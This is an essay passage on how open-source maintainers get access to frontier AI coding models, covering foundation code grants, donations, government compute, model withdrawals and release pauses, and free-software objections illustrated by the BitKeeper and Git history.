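Foundations that host open-source projects can negotiate for all their maintainers at once. In November 2026, Anthropic gave the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the server-management system Kubernetes, 3,000 codes for six months of Ultra (Krook and Dvoretskyi 2026, *Now Available*). CNCF's *Project Services* limits the codes to people whom a project officially lists as maintainers. The foundation said in its January newsletter that it had more than 2,000 maintainers and 300,000 contributors (CNCF 2026). There were probably enough codes for every maintainer, but maintainers are fewer than 1% of the contributors.

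Unlike individual applicants, maintainers of small CNCF projects who use this route need no minimum number of downloads, because the foundation has already accepted their projects. CNCF maintainers can also use GitHub Copilot Enterprise, which includes a coding agent and an automated reviewer. *Now Available* (Dvoretskyi, 2025) presents it as a way to reduce burnout, and the foundation's list of services mentions no six-month limit for it. Projects without a foundation can apply to companies such as Ona, which offers up to $200 a month in credits for its own review agents, depending on how much the applicant contributes to open source.

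Donations could reach smaller projects. In *Launching opub*, Kellen describes a service that turns donations to a project into credits for more than 30 models. Any public GitHub project can register, and donors can see how many tokens it uses, but not what its maintainers ask the models to do. The service gave $50 to each of the first 20 eligible projects with at least 100 stars. At Ramp's October price, $50 would pay for about 11 pull requests of median size, enough to help a small project clear some old bugs, but the whole launch offer was worth only $1,000. The service still has to find donors, and popular projects will probably attract them most easily here too.

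Larger sums have gone to foundations for other purposes. In April the Apache Software Foundation (2026) started a $10 million initiative, with an initial $1.75 million, to strengthen the open-source software that AI systems are built on. According to FOSS Force's *Apache Spins Anthropic’s $1.5M Into ‘Responsible AI’ Initiative*, $1.5 million of the initial money was a gift from Anthropic that the foundation had announced a day earlier as support for its infrastructure. Spending on build systems and staff may help projects more than tokens would, but it doesn't give a volunteer access to a frontier model.

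Governments have mostly paid for computing for research. The US National AI Research Resource began a pilot in 2024 that gives researchers and teachers computing time and access to some commercial models. In 2025 Swiss public universities released the weights, training code and data details of Apertus, a model trained on a public supercomputer. Apertus is far behind the frontier, and a maintainer with no research project would not normally qualify for the American scheme. A public service that gave any open-source developer an allowance on a strong open-weight model would fill this gap. A job as large as Akita's chat application costs $2.59 on GLM 5.3, so one such job a week for each of 10,000 developers would cost about $1.3 million a year.

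### Models that money could not buy

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary. The public equivalent, Fable 5, came out 63 days later, so most volunteers and companies were about two months behind the selected organisations, however much they could pay. That gap was shorter than the three months by which the best open-weight model trailed the public frontier in December. The delay probably mattered little for ordinary programming, but it gave the selected organisations a head start in security. In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects free vulnerability checks (Dent, 2026, *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*).

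The government can also remove a model that people are already using. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the government's new role as a licensing system in practice. Users had almost no time to prepare. An Axios report, quoted in the discussion that EvgeniyZh started, says that Amazon and at least five other companies called officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning, and that the models were shut down by Friday night.

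A 19-day interruption is about a tenth of a six-month plan. Most developers could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's, so few projects would have had to stop. But a large company can more easily pay for several providers and keep its tools working with all of them, while a volunteer with one free subscription has to pay for a replacement or wait. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it, although few of them can run the largest models at home.

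At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also delayed training its next model. Anthropic's chief executive wants companies and governments to slow AI development enough to make it safe, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety researchers at the time.

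The pause applies to new models, so subscribers can still use Fable 5.2. The pause may even narrow the gap between volunteers and most companies, since neither can buy anything newer from Anthropic and open-weight developers have more time to catch up. Anthropic's own staff and any partners with early access could gain an advantage. A long pause would increase that advantage, unless a competitor released an equally strong model.

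Access also depends on where people live. Applicants to Anthropic's programme must live in a country where the company offers Claude, and US sanctions and export controls exclude some people entirely. A maintainer in China cannot get access by spending more, but can use Chinese open-weight models, which trail frontier models by a few months.

### The objection to depending on a service

Richard Stallman defines free software by users' freedom, not price, so a Claude Ultra plan that costs nothing still doesn't qualify. His 2010 essay *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* argues that some online services take away more control than a closed program does. Someone who runs a closed program at least has a copy of it, whereas someone who uses a service sends data to somebody else's computer, where the operator can read it, change the program or switch the program off.

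Stallman objects to *service as a software substitute*, which means using an online service for work that people could do with their own copy of a program. The objection does not cover services such as publishing a message for others to read, which necessarily involves other people's computers. A coding agent on a company's server is a clear example of what Stallman opposes, because people can edit their own source code on their own computers. The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, applied this argument to GitHub Copilot in 2021. The objection would still apply if prices fell or the free plans became permanent.

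Running an open-weight model at home partly solves the problem of depending on a provider, because nobody else can change or remove the model. But in 2024 the Free Software Foundation said that it could not call a machine-learning program free unless its training data and related scripts were free too, and few open-weight models meet that standard. Developers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company still rely on a service, but they can move to another host that offers the same model, which Fable's users cannot do if Anthropic withdraws it.

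The best-known example of such dependence is BitKeeper, a closed program for recording changes to source code. In 2002 Linus Torvalds began using it to manage the Linux kernel. BitMover, the company that made it, let open-source developers use it for free but barred them from working on competing tools. Many kernel developers disliked the arrangement, although Torvalds found BitKeeper made the work much faster. In early 2005 Andrew Tridgell, who had not accepted BitKeeper's licence, wrote a program that could fetch data from its servers. BitMover's chief executive, Larry McVoy, objected and ended the free version.

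Torvalds started writing a replacement, Git, on 3 April 2005. Four days later Git was storing its own source code, and in June the kernel developers used it for a full release. Git is now the standard tool for version control, and GitHub is built around it.

BitMover did withdraw its gift, as supporters of free software had warned a company could. But the kernel had three productive years with BitKeeper, its code stayed free throughout, and the interruption was short. Switching models is easier than leaving BitKeeper was, because agents work on ordinary text files, whereas BitKeeper held the project's history. But building a replacement for a frontier model is far harder, because no volunteer can train one in a few weeks. A project that loses its model therefore depends on competitors and open-weight developers to offer something nearly as good. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms also restrict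 customers from using their models to build competing ones, much as BitMover's licence did.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that is now Git's legal home, has objected to closed coding tools for years. In 2022 it stopped using GitHub and urged other projects to leave, partly because of Copilot. Its 2024 statement on AI-assisted programming describes a tool it could support, with open software, an open model and open training data. This is a goal rather than a rule for its members, and no frontier model comes close to meeting it. Projects that have banned AI-written contributions, including Gentoo and NetBSD in 2024, did so mainly because of copyright, though Gentoo also cited quality and ethics. A ban for those reasons would also apply to code from a local model.

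### Whether the code stays free

Defenders of closed agents can reply that the tool does not determine the licence of what people make with it. The Rust version of Bun is open source although Claude wrote it, and anyone can change it with a text editor and a free compiler. The GNU project's history supports this reply, since Stallman and others wrote the first GNU programs on closed Unix systems when no free system existed. But Stallman justified this as a way to build a replacement, and the project stopped using Unix once it had one. A developer could make the same argument for using Claude to improve software that runs open-weight models, but not for using it to write a game.

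The reply is right about the licence, but the freedom to change a program is worth less if people can no longer understand it. Suppose agents write 100,000 lines that no maintainer has read. Anyone may legally change them, but most people would need an agent to do it safely, perhaps one as capable as the agent that wrote them. The project would then depend on a model budget even though its code was free. Balter avoids this by reading every change that agents make to the WordPress plugin, and could carry on without agents at a slower pace. A project can find out how dependent it has become by occasionally asking a maintainer to fix an ordinary bug without an agent.
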